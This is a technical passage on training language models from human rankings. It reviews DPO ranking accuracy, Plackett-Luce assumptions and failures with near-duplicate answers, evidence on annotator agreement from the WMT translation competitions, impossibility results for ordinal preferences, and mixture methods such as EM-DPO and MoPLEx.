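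For example, Zephyr-7B, a model trained with DPO, gave the preferred answer the higher probability in only 42% of pairs in one dataset. Preferred answers are often longer, and longer answers tend to have a lower total probability because each extra token reduces it. When Chen and colleagues used the average log-probability per token instead, accuracy rose to 54%, still close to chance.

They also worked out how well a perfectly trained policy would do. If a share α of people prefer answer w to answer l, the best policy under the RLHF or DPO objective satisfies

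$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives the worse answer 100 times the probability of the better one, 73% of people prefer the better one, and β is 0.1. The last factor is then about 21,000, so a perfectly trained policy would make the better answer about 200 times as likely as the worse one. Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect training would give Zephyr an accuracy of 99%, or 98% when measured per token, at the median of the β values they tried.

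In practice, training stops far short of this. If the starting model is 100 times more likely to give the worse answer than the better one, and training reduces that to 20 times, the implicit rewards are in the right order because they measure change from the starting model. But the policy is still more likely to give the worse answer. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely reverses the starting model's order, and proved that even mild errors in that order can be very hard to correct.

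A listwise loss trains on the order directly, but in later experiments by Haldar and colleagues it still left many pairs in the wrong order, as measured by average log-probability per token. Plackett-Luce DPO raised the share of pairs in the right order from 48.6% to 52.2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and from 67.9% to 68.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. The best f-RPO versions reached 56.6% and 70.0%. The 7B model put all five answers in the right order for 3.0% of prompts before training, 4.4% after Plackett-Luce DPO and at most 5.1% after f-RPO, compared with 0.8% for random guessing.

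These rankings should have been relatively easy to learn, because the researchers had removed the close calls. Even before this filtering, the smallest of the models that wrote the answers had produced the worst one in nearly 80% of the complete rankings. But training lasted only one pass through 1,675 prompts, or about 105 updates. The test supports the 2024 finding but doesn't show that longer training on rankings would also fail.

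A model with low ranking accuracy can still write good answers. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rise together early in training, while the policy is still close to the starting model. Once the policy is far from the starting model, the two tend to move in opposite directions. A developer who wants better answers should therefore test newly generated answers directly.

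### Rankings made by people

None of these listwise experiments trained on rankings made by people. Tang and Feng used a reward model to rank the answers, as did Haldar and colleagues. Wu and colleagues used a reward model when the policy generated the answers, and took their fixed rankings from UltraFeedback's AI scores. Katkuri and colleagues used a vision-language model, and Blume and colleagues knew the order because they had added the errors themselves. So these experiments do not show whether training on full rankings by human labelers produces better models than training on the pairs those rankings contain, or how large any gain would be.

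The results may not hold for human rankings, because those reflect disagreements between people and a single reward model's rankings do not. Haldar and colleagues also removed about 40% of their complete rankings because the scores were tied or too close together. A developer who hires people to rank answers would have many such near-ties, and the lower positions in those rankings might be too unreliable to help.

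The swapped-neighbour test by Wu and colleagues imitates close calls. In that test, the listwise loss still beat pairwise DPO for the 8B model and still trailed it for the 0.6B model. But the swaps followed a fixed rule, whereas people disagree in different ways. A direct test would train one model on complete human rankings and another on all the pairs from those rankings, with the same number of updates. New labelers would then compare the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them.

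## Do people rank as the models assume?

People follow the Plackett-Luce model only roughly. The model assumes that all labelers judge by the same rewards, rank from the top down, make independent errors, and compare two answers the same way regardless of which other answers are shown. Labelers actually differ in taste, repeat their mistakes, and split their choices between answers with the same content. How much this harms training depends on what labelers report and which loss the developer uses.

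### Choosing from the top down

The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual competition between translation systems. For years its annotators ranked up to five translations of a sentence by giving each a label from 1 to 5. They submitted all the labels at once, so they could have started with the worst translation or compared the middle ones first (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011, *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*).

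This matters less than it might seem, because a labeler who adds a random error to each answer's reward and sorts the totals also produces Plackett-Luce rankings if the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution.

Large positive errors are more common than large negative ones in the Gumbel distribution, so under the model, last place is stronger evidence than first place. If five answers have equal estimated rewards, ranking one last pushes its reward down by 1.28 units, while ranking it first pushes its reward up by 0.80. The Gumbel assumption suits a labeler who sometimes overlooks a serious flaw, but not one who sometimes mistakes a correct claim for an error.

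### What a near-copy does

Plackett-Luce also assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), meaning the odds of choosing one answer over another do not depend on which other answers are shown. This follows from the formula, where the ratio of two answers' choice probabilities is e raised to the difference between their rewards.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows why this fails for text. Suppose a language model has to guess a person's favourite pet, and half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. If the options are "dog" and "cat", each gets half the choices. If "feline" is added, Plackett-Luce with equal rewards gives each option 1/3. But dog lovers would still choose "dog", and cat lovers would split between "cat" and "feline", so the real shares would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The odds of "dog" against "cat" would double, even though people's preferences between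 dogs and cats haven't changed.

Near-copies are common in RLHF because developers often sample several answers from the same model, which may give the same advice in different words.

### How training can favour the less popular answer

In an example from Xu and colleagues, 60% of people prefer one kind of answer, 40% prefer another, and no one cares which answer of their preferred kind they get. Labelers see two answers of the popular kind and one of the other, and pick the best.

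The 60% split their choices, so each popular answer wins 30% of the time and the less popular one wins 40%. Maximum likelihood matches these shares by giving the less popular answer a reward that is higher by log(0.4/0.3), or 0.29. Policy training then favours the kind of answer that fewer people prefer. If the starting model gives the popular kind 80% of the time and β is 0.1, the best policy gives it only 18% of the time. DPO has the same problem because its best policy is the same.

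If labelers instead compare one answer of each kind, the popular answer wins 60% of the time. Its estimated reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, so training correctly favors it.

Xu and colleagues also prove more generally that, for lists sampled from the starting model, the estimated reward favours the less popular kind if the share of people who prefer the popular kind is below a threshold. That threshold is the popular kind's average share of the answers in lists that contain both kinds. If the starting model gives the popular kind 80% of the time, the threshold is 50% for pairs, 60% for lists of three, 66% for lists of four and 77% for lists of nine. So the failure is more likely when the starting model already gives mostly popular answers.

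The researchers reproduced the failure in a reward model built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. Their only prompt asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 gave short answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the labelers, looking for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70%. It chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether it saw two answers or four.

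The reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases after training on 800 pairs. When it was trained instead on 800 lists with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it did worse than random guessing and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. In those lists, the three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, or about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer got 30%.

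This experiment used one prompt and simulated labelers, so it shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it happens with human data. Ziegler and colleagues' labelers chose the best of four texts, so their training loss was exposed to this failure.

### Complete rankings and pairs

Xu and colleagues studied labelers who name only the best answer, but we can extend their example to complete rankings. Suppose everyone ranks their preferred kind of answer above the other kind and orders near-copies at random. The table shows how much higher the estimated reward is for the popular kind than for the other, given unlimited data. The difference is 0.41 when labelers compare one answer of each kind.

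| Answers on the list | Best answer only | Complete ranking, Plackett-Luce loss | Complete ranking, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two popular, one less popular | −0.29 | +0.69 | +0.41 |
| One popular, four less popular | +1.79 | −0.08 | +0.41 |

Only the loss on all pairs gives the same result for both lists, because 60% of people prefer the popular answer in every pair that contains both kinds. The Plackett-Luce loss exaggerates the gap in the first row and reverses it in the second, where 60% of labelers put the popular answer first and 40% put it last. The loss gives last place more weight than first, so at equal rewards the downward push on the popular answer's reward is 0.4 × 1.28 = 0.51 and the upward push is only 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.48.

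This is a reason to split rankings into pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did, even though splitting loses some precision when Plackett-Luce is correct. But the pairs have to come from a complete ranking. Xu and colleagues suggest that converting a choice from a longer list into several pairwise choices could be more robust, but pairing the winner with each loser gives the same results here as the best-only column. This is because when someone chooses one popular answer, these pairs don't record that they also prefer the other popular answer to the third.

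Researchers also apply IIA to trained policies instead of labelers' choices. In simulations from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), RLHF chose the majority's favourite of two options but switched to the other when the data included a third. Reliable labelers would not prevent this, because it results from how training combines different people's preferences.

### How consistently people ranked translations

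WMT provides years of evidence on how people rank short texts. Bojar and colleagues analysed its 2010 data, in which annotators sometimes judged the same pair of translations twice. Excluding comparisons with human translations, which are easier to judge, the agreement scores imply that annotators repeated their own judgments about 73% of the time and matched another annotator's about 63% of the time. Annotators could answer "better", "worse" or "tied", so random answers would agree about a third of the time.

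If everyone judged by the same rewards and made independent errors, these two rates would be equal. The gap of about 11 percentage points suggests that annotators have lasting differences in taste, although some may have remembered their earlier reply. But annotators contradicted themselves on about 27% of repeated pairs, so differences in taste can't explain all the disagreement.

Annotators in later competitions still often disagreed with each other and with their own earlier judgments. Kappa is an agreement score on which 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. From 2012 to 2016, the average kappa between WMT annotators ranged from 0.26 to 0.41, and the average for repeated judgments by the same annotator ranged from 0.41 to 0.60.

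Annotators also agreed less on longer sentences. In the 2010 data, agreement was reasonably high only for sentences of up to 10 words, and the median sentence had 20. Bojar and colleagues therefore recommended showing fewer translations at a time or splitting long sentences. A language model's answer can be hundreds of words long, so people asked to rank nine of them may also agree poorly.

These figures don't show how agreement changes as K grows, because WMT's lists had at most five translations. After correcting for chance, agreement between researchers in OpenAI's early projects was about the same for four options as for two, but the two-option and four-option comparisons used different texts. A direct test would put the same pair of answers in lists of two, four and nine, vary their positions, and measure how often labelers change their minds about the pair and how long they take.

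Ties were another difficulty, because Plackett-Luce does not allow them and about 17% of the comparisons in 2010 were ties. WMT's official score counted a tie as a success for both systems, which helped systems that often produced similar translations. One English-to-Czech system, CU-Bojar, won or tied 65.6% of its comparisons, against 62.1% for its rival PC-Trans. Counting only wins reversed the order, with 45.0% for CU-Bojar and 49.4% for PC-Trans. Bojar and colleagues recommended ignoring ties, which gives both systems a win rate of about 57%.

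### Why WMT stopped using rankings

In 2017, WMT made direct assessment, in which an annotator sees one translation and scores it from 0 to 100, its official method. *Results of the WMT17 Metrics Shared Task* (Bojar, Graham and Kamran, 2017) gives two reasons for the change. Annotators had found it hard to agree, and direct assessment simplified the task because they only had to compare a translation with a human translation in the same language. Direct assessment also avoided a bias against translations that often appeared beside very good ones.

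That bias could arise even if the other translations did not change people's judgments. Under Bradley-Terry, a system with a reward of 1 wins 73% of its comparisons against a system with a reward of 0, but only 27% against one with a reward of 2. A system's raw win rate is therefore lower when it faces stronger competitors, even if annotators behave exactly as the model assumes. Fitting rewards to the comparisons corrects for this, and WMT had used a method of that kind since 2014.

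Another reason for the switch, according to *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022), was that the number of pairs grows rapidly with the number of systems. Ten systems form 45 pairs, and 20 form 190.

Direct assessment was also expected to save time. Graham (2016), in *Direct Assessment*, a presentation at WMT, estimated that ranking took about eight hours of work per system, compared with about two and a half hours for scoring 500 translations. She cautiously put the saving at half, since some systems might need more scores. Most of the saving came from judging fewer translations, because the time per translation was almost the same. A ranking task of three lists of up to five translations took five minutes, or about 20 seconds per translation, while scoring 100 translations took half an hour, or 18 seconds each.

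When WMT tried both ranking and direct assessment in 2016, the two methods put the translation systems in nearly the same order. Their scores correlated at 0.92 or higher for every language pair WMT tested. Direct assessment still needed strict quality control. When crowd workers scored how well translations conveyed the meaning, WMT rejected about half of their scores.

WMT's experience does not show that a single score is more reliable than a single ranking. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) cites earlier evidence that people agree more when they rank translations than when they score them on a fixed scale such as 1 to 5. Some researchers kept using rankings after 2017. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes an evaluation that had people rank three translations of each sentence because this made it easy to show the neighbouring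 sentences too.

Unlike RLHF, WMT also needed an average score for each system, so many errors in individual judgments cancelled out. To get reliable scores for individual translations, Bojar, Graham and Kamran averaged at least 15 judgments of each one. A reward model has to learn from individual answers, but InstructGPT's developers usually had only one labeler's ranking for each prompt.

WMT later moved on from direct assessment as well. Annotators in its 2025 competition used Error Span Annotation, marking the faulty parts of each translation and also scoring it, according to *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025). *Error Span Annotation* (2024) had found that this method ordered systems about as well as a more detailed error-marking method, and better than an earlier form of direct scoring.

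Ranking can be difficult even with only two translations. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) compared side-by-side ranking with marking errors. The methods mostly agreed on the order of the systems, but ranking produced many ties. Two English-to-German systems tied in two of three rounds because the choices were too coarse to capture small differences.

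### What developers can repair

Training and screening labelers can reduce careless errors and disagreement about the instructions. But even a careful labeler who has to name one winner will choose arbitrarily between two equally good versions of the same answer.

Using pairs solves the problem in the example by Xu and colleagues, but loses the time that longer rankings can save. Collecting short rankings and training on all the pairs within them still saves some of that time and gives the same result as collecting pairs separately. Shorter lists are also safer when the answers are long.

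Developers can also remove duplicates. In 2016, WMT showed identical translations once and gave every system that produced them the same rank. This is easy for exact copies but harder for paraphrases. Removing exact copies would not have fixed the Oppenheimer experiment, where the GPT-4 answers could differ in wording but still appeal to the same labelers.

Another option is to let labelers mark several answers as best. In the pet example, cat lovers could mark both "cat" and "feline", and each of the three options would count as best half the time. Pairing every marked answer with every unmarked one gives all three equal rewards. Bojar and colleagues expected marking only the top translations to take much less time than ranking all five. They also found that scoring systems by how often they came top gave nearly the same order as the official score.

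Keeping only the best and worst answers removes middle positions that labelers may not judge reliably. It also gives the correct gap of 0.41 for both lists in the table. But when labelers follow Plackett-Luce, this method exaggerates the reward gaps.

A developer can instead change the feedback model. Tang and Feng describe random-utility models, which also add an error to each reward but don't require the Gumbel distribution. Such a model can handle near-copies only if the errors for similar answers are correlated, so that a person who likes "cat" more than average also tends to like "feline" more than average. If the errors are normally distributed but independent, "dog", "cat" and "feline" still get a third of the choices each when their rewards are equal.

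The nested logit model does this by putting similar answers in a group. A number λ between 0 and 1 controls how closely their errors are related, and λ = 1 gives the usual Plackett-Luce choice probabilities. If "cat" and "feline" form a group and all three rewards are equal, the probability of choosing "dog" is

$$P(\text{dog})=\frac{1}{1+2^{\lambda}}$$

The table shows this probability for several values of λ. The last column shows the popular kind's estimated lead when labelers name only the best answer in the earlier list of two popular answers and one less popular one.

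| λ | Probability of "dog" | Popular kind's estimated lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | −0.29 |
| 0.5 | 41% | +0.06 |
| 0.2 | 47% | +0.27 |
| Close to 0 | 50% | +0.41 |

Even a moderate correlation is enough to give the lead the right sign, but the developer has to decide which answers belong together and choose or estimate λ. A measure of text similarity might identify paraphrases, but would be less likely to find answers that appeal to the same people for other reasons. Tang and Feng's framework could use a nested logit model if the model's rewards can be estimated efficiently, but they did not test one. Their Mallows-type losses don't assume IIA, but count places in the ranking and so treat a near-copy like any other answer.

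## What can rankings not reveal?

Rankings do not record how much better one answer is than another, so a developer cannot directly use them to weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another. Pairwise comparisons also do not show whether labelers disagree because their tastes differ or because they choose at random. With longer rankings, a developer can often tell these cases apart, but only by fitting a model that allows for different tastes.

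### Two models and two prompts

Suppose two models give identical answers to all but two prompts. The first prompt asks for the dose of a medicine, and model 1 gives the right dose while model 2 gives a dangerous one. The second asks for a birthday message, and model 2 writes a slightly nicer one. A labeler ranks model 1 higher on the first prompt and model 2 higher on the second. The labeler would have submitted the same two rankings if model 1's answer to the first prompt had been better only by a comma.

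Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, turn this example into an impossibility result. They assume that the developer has consistent preferences between whole models, and show that these preferences then take the form of a sum over prompts:

$$U(\pi)=\sum_x\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt raises every model's total equally, so it doesn't change which model is better. Multiplying those rewards by 100 can change which model is better, but it leaves the order of the answers the same, so rankings can't reveal the difference.

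The proof uses two possible developers who agree on which answer to each prompt is better, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. Both would give the same error-free comparisons, so any training algorithm picks the same model for both and is wrong for one of them. More comparisons or longer rankings would not help, because multiplying a prompt's rewards by a positive number preserves the order of any number of answers.

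This problem arises only when the developer can't train the policy to give the best answer to every prompt. Policy training involves such trade-offs because the drift penalty and the size of the network limit what the policy can learn. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples during a DPO run and found that the loss on 27% of them ended higher than it started, even though the overall loss fell. Some of those increases could reflect mistaken labels or overfitting rather than conflicts between prompts.

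### How large the loss can be

The two-developer proof shows that an algorithm must sometimes choose the wrong model, but not how much worse that model is. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) quantifies this difference.

They assume that a language model learns a fixed set of m strategies in pretraining, such as answering directly or checking every step, and that later training changes only which strategy the model uses for which prompt. The model can't tell all prompts apart, so it has to treat many of them alike. A labeler compares every pair of strategies on every prompt without mistakes, which gives the algorithm a complete ranking of the strategies for each prompt.

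This resembles an election in which the prompts are voters and the strategies are candidates. In voting theory, distortion is the best achievable total utility divided by the total utility a voting rule achieves. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi prove that for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, some set of utilities makes the distortion at least of order √m, provided there are far more prompts than strategies or internal categories.

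The argument is easiest to follow with 100 strategies and a model that can't distinguish any of the prompts:

1. Divide the prompts into ten equal groups. Each group ranks a different strategy first and puts the remaining strategies in a fixed order.
2. The trained model has to divide its use among the strategies, so it uses at least one of the ten favourites no more than 10% of the time.
3. For the group that prefers this neglected strategy, set its utility to almost 1 and the utility of everything else to almost 0. For the other nine groups, set the utility of every strategy to about 0.01.

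Tiny differences between the utilities keep them consistent with the rankings the algorithm received. Always using the neglected strategy would give an average utility of 0.109, but the trained model gets at most 0.019, less than a fifth as much. This is a worst case, because the utilities are set after the algorithm has made its choice. The proof shows that no algorithm can guarantee a good result from rankings alone, but typical losses may be smaller.

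### Why reasoning might suffer most

If all pairs are compared equally often, training a reward model on pairs ranks options by their Borda count. Under this voting rule, an option gets one point on each prompt for every other option it beats. The table adds numbers to an example from Zhao, Dai and Awasthi in which the model must use one strategy for all three prompts.

| Strategy | Utility on prompt 1 | Utility on prompt 2 | Utility on prompt 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
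|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

Strategy C has the highest total utility, but A gets the most points. C is not the best on any prompt, and the rankings don't show how narrowly it loses on the first two or how badly A does on the third.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi argue that careful reasoning is often like strategy C. Their main example is backtracking, in which a model returns to an earlier step and corrects it. Suppose a direct strategy solves 80 of 100 problems, and a backtracking strategy solves the same 80 plus 15 more. If labelers prefer the shorter answer whenever both are correct, the direct strategy wins 80 comparisons and the backtracking strategy wins 15. Training on these comparisons favours the strategy that solves fewer problems, unless the model can tell in advance which problems need backtracking.

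Their experiments support parts of this argument. When the researchers corrupted the chain of thought, a model trained on reasoning traces lost much less accuracy than an ordinary model. Gemini 2.0 Pro classified most of the backtracking in answers by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, as serving no purpose. This suggests that R1 backtracks habitually rather than only when needed.

The researchers also selected 50 problems and found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini, used in place of a labeler, chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. This held with both InstructGPT's labeling instructions and a short request to pick the better answer.

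This last test included only correct answers, so it left out the problems where backtracking helps most. The researchers also did not train a model on these preferences to see whether its reasoning got worse. The result is still a plausible warning for developers who show labelers the full reasoning. If labelers saw only the final answers, they would have no reason to penalize backtracking.

A developer could ask labelers to mark a tie unless one answer is much better. In the example with 100 problems, the 80 comparisons between correct answers would become ties, and the backtracking strategy would win the other comparisons 15 to 0. This works when success is close to all-or-nothing, but it discards smaller differences in quality.

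A little cardinal feedback can help more generally. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi cite a voting rule that combines rankings with a few numerical questions and keeps the distortion below a constant, however many candidates there are. The number of numerical questions grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 multiplies the number of questions by nine, while the number of pairs rises from 45 to 499,500. The guarantee comes from ordinary elections and requires accurate numerical answers, so a developer can't use it to work out how many ratings a language model would need.

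### Training with measured strengths

Whitfill and Slocum tested whether knowing the strength of preferences improves training. Five labelers stated how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. The researchers then trained policies with a variant of DPO, called CDPO, whose loss for a pair is

$$(s_{y'}-s_y-w)^2$$

Here, s is the implicit reward and w is the amount the labeler would pay to get answer y′ instead of answer y. Ordinary DPO uses only the direction of each preference.

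In the first experiment, two models differed on just three prompts, so labelers could also say which model they preferred overall. CDPO chose the model they preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%, counting either choice as correct when the labeler had no preference. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where CDPO was correct 44 times and DPO 16 times. Knowing which response labelers preferred was therefore usually enough, but knowing how strongly they preferred it helped when the methods disagreed.

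The second experiment used a reward model in place of people. CDPO learned from the exact differences between the reward model's scores, while DPO learned only which score was higher. CDPO's answers had an average reward about 50% higher than DPO's. Because the same reward model provided the training labels and scored the final answers, the result shows the potential benefit of accurate preference strengths but does not show whether people can provide them.

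The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the labelers' real data.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better than DPO on important pairs and worse on matters of style, as the theory predicts. But the gains are a few percentage points, and both models are close to chance on important pairs. CDPO also replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared one, so the two methods differ in both loss and data. Training with the squared loss on preference directions alone would separate the two effects.

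### Can the frequency of choices reveal strength?

The strongest reply to both impossibility results is that real labelers make errors, and how often they err shows how far apart two rewards are. Under Plackett-Luce, the gap between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a labeler prefers the first answer. Suppose 95% of labelers prefer model 1's answer about the medicine, and 60% prefer model 2's birthday message. The gaps are 2.94 and 0.41, so model 1 is better overall. The impossibility proofs assume that labelers make no errors, so they don't cover this case. If everyone shares one reward and errors follow Plackett-Luce, enough rankings identify the better model.

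Whitfill and Slocum object that preference datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, which can't show how often people would choose each answer. A reward model partly makes up for this by learning from similar prompts and answers. Very large gaps between answers remain hard to measure, because almost everyone picks the same answer whatever the size of the gap.

The method also requires the developer to know how errors depend on the strength of a preference. Whitfill and Slocum's payment data are weak evidence against Bradley-Terry. They cite the data because its distribution is more sharply peaked than a logistic curve, but Bradley-Terry makes an assumption about errors on a single pair of answers, not about how gaps vary across thousands of pairs. Their more basic objection is that a trivial difference can be as easy to see as an important one.

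Zhao, Dai and Awasthi show what happens under a different rule, in which the chance of choosing an answer is proportional to its utility:

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{u_1}{u_1+u_2}$$

Under this rule, labelers choose the first answer 75% of the time whether the utilities are 0.9 and 0.3 or 0.09 and 0.03, even though the gap is ten times larger in the first case. The data therefore determine each prompt's utilities only up to an unknown multiplier, which a developer needs to know to compare prompts. As a result, the worst-case distortion is at least of order m, even with unlimited data.

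This rule is Plackett-Luce with the reward defined as the logarithm of utility, so the two rules can fit any set of rankings equally well. They differ only in whether the developer should add up rewards or utilities. The developer can't settle that question from the rankings, because the answer depends on what the developer values, not on how labelers choose.

### When people want different things

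Choice frequencies are also misleading when they reflect disagreement between people. Suppose the reward for answer A is 2 higher than for B among 60% of people, and 4 lower among the other 40%. If each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with their own rewards, A wins 54% of comparisons. Fitting a single Bradley-Terry model to everyone's choices then gives a reward gap of 0.14 in A's favour, although the average reward is 0.4 higher for B.

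This happens because choice probabilities level off as the gap grows. Someone with a gap of 4 picks their preferred answer 98% of the time, compared with 88% for a gap of 2, so the stronger preference has little extra influence on the total. The calculation also assumes that one unit of reward means the same thing for everybody, which a developer might reasonably dispute.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) concludes that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous preferences when people differ in this way. It shows that DPO's policy follows the Borda count instead. With full feedback from each type of user, a developer can learn the policy with the highest average reward.

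Pairwise comparisons can hide disagreement completely. Suppose half of the labelers rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. The table compares their pairwise results with those of labelers who order the answers at random.

| What labelers report | Two opposed groups | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Preference on any pair | 50% each way | 50% each way |
| Best of three | A 50%, B 0%, C 50% | 33% each |
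| Complete ranking | 2 orders, 50% each | 6 orders, 17% each |

No number of comparisons could distinguish the two cases if each labeler makes only one. Three-way rankings make the difference obvious because each ranking records several of one person's preferences.

Collecting rankings doesn't help, however, if the developer fits a single reward to each answer. The loss on all pairs gives A, B and C equal rewards. The full Plackett-Luce loss gives B a reward 0.35 higher than the others and assigns a probability of about 17% to each of the two orders people submitted, barely more than the one in six expected if they chose at random. To benefit from the longer rankings, the developer needs a mixture model, which assumes several types of people and gives each type its own rewards.

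Even complete rankings don't show whether labelers disagree with each other or are individually inconsistent. A mix of A, B, C and C, B, A rankings could come from two groups with opposite preferences, or from labelers who each switch at random between the two orders. To find out which, the developer has to ask the same people again.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) analyses disagreement in pairwise comparisons. A 50-50 split could come from random choice, a lasting split between people, or people who see no difference but have to pick an answer. The paper proves that the rate at which two different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person contradicts their earlier reply, equals half the amount of lasting disagreement, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If a 50-50 split comes from two fixed, opposed groups, different people disagree half the time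 but nobody contradicts themselves. If everyone chooses at random, both rates are 50%.

Repeating a question can't distinguish random choice from hidden ties, because labelers who see no difference also contradict themselves half the time. Letting labelers mark a tie or decline to choose solves this problem. A developer needs both repeated questions and these extra options to separate all three explanations.

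In the WMT translation competitions, the two disagreement rates differed by about 11 percentage points. Annotators could mark ties, though, so Saravanan and colleagues' formula doesn't apply exactly.

### Finding the groups

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) ask whether a developer can identify different tastes when each person makes only one choice. They model a person's reward as a weighted sum of known features of the answer, such as its relevance and style, with weights that vary between people.

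Comparing only two answers at a time cannot always reveal people's weights, even with an infinite number of people. If half of the people have one set of weights and the other half have the same weights with the signs reversed, people split 50-50 on every pair of answers, whether the weights are large or small.

Three options can be enough. Suppose a single feature has the values 1, 0 and −1 for answers A, B and C. One half of the people give it a weight of w and the other half a weight of −w. B then wins with probability

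$$P(B)=\frac{1}{e^{w}+1+e^{-w}}$$

B's share falls from 33% when w is 0 to 24% when w is 1 and 12% when w is 2. The result from a single set of three answers isn't conclusive, since B might also lose because everyone dislikes it, in which case it would lose to A and C in pairwise comparisons too. Chidambaram and colleagues rely on an earlier economics theorem that choices among three options identify the whole distribution of weights if the features vary enough from question to question.

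The paper also proposes EM-DPO, an algorithm that trains a separate policy for each type of labeler. It estimates the probability that each labeler belongs to each type, then trains every policy on all the data, giving more weight to data from labelers who probably belong to that policy's type. It repeats these two steps as the policies improve. A second algorithm combines the policies into one that limits how much any group loses compared with its own best policy.

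Another approach is to offer users several answers. Cai and Zheng (2026) prove in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* that a policy offering k answers can guarantee a win rate of k/(k + 1) against any policy that gives one answer, if users pick their favourite.

However, three answers are not always enough to identify the types. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) study a fixed set of answers to which each type can assign any rewards. They prove that rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer answers can't always identify a mixture of k types. Two types therefore require at least four answers, and the paper shows that four are enough.

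This doesn't contradict the result on three choices. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that the same feature weights apply to every prompt, so they can combine evidence from many sets of three answers. Zhao, Piech and Xia make no such assumption. Even under their result, three-way rankings can show that people differ without revealing exactly what each group wants.

Labelers don't always have to rank every answer. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves that, with four or more answers, rankings of the top three can identify two types, as can rankings of the top two combined with pairwise comparisons.

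### MoPLEx

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies mixtures of Plackett-Luce models to language models. It gives an example with two equally common groups, one that ranks four answers A, B, C, D and another that ranks them B, A, D, C. If the groups instead ranked them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D, rankings of any three answers would look the same. Three-answer rankings therefore show that people disagree about A and B and about C and D, but not which of these preferences go together. A ranking of all four answers shows this directly.

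Human rankings are often too short for the number of groups, so MoPLEx lengthens them with extra answers generated by the base model. It places these below the answers the labeler ranked, without ranking them against each other. It then fits several Plackett-Luce models by the same two-step method as EM-DPO. To reduce computation, it runs each model on only a few of the answers and estimates the scores of the rest from the gradients.

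Li and colleagues tested this with a 0.6-billion-parameter model on two datasets. In UltraFeedback, the four "groups" were scoring criteria, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and each ranking contained four answers. In Persona, the groups were 12 demographic profiles, and the data were pairwise comparisons. The table shows how often each method assigned a test ranking to the correct group and how often it ordered two answers correctly for that group.

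| Method | UltraFeedback, group | UltraFeedback, order | Persona, group | Persona, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one policy | not applicable | 58.2% | not applicable | 57.7% |
| LiPO, one policy | not applicable | 63.3% | not applicable | 57.1% |
| Best of three earlier mixture methods | 27.2% | 60.6% | 19.6% | 53.2% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 75.0% | 57.1% | 76.4% |

The earlier mixture methods, including EM-DPO, did little better than chance at finding the four UltraFeedback groups. MoPLEx found them much more often and predicted the order of answers better on average, although DPO and LiPO did better on truthfulness.

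Most of MoPLEx's improvement in predicting order comes from using a mixture. Replacing the mixture with a single Plackett-Luce model lowered its average accuracy on UltraFeedback from 75.0% to 65.5%. Removing the generated answers lowered it to 70.7%, and splitting the rankings into pairs lowered it to 71.6%. These last two drops are not much larger than the variation between training runs, which was nearly 3 percentage points.

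The generated answers also provide no new information about what people want. Li and colleagues prove that adding answers can make the groups identifiable, but their proof covers data in which any answer could be among those ranked. In training, MoPLEx always ranks the generated answers last. The researchers checked the assumption that these answers are worse using models trained on each UltraFeedback criterion, and more than 81% of the generated answers scored below the original ones.

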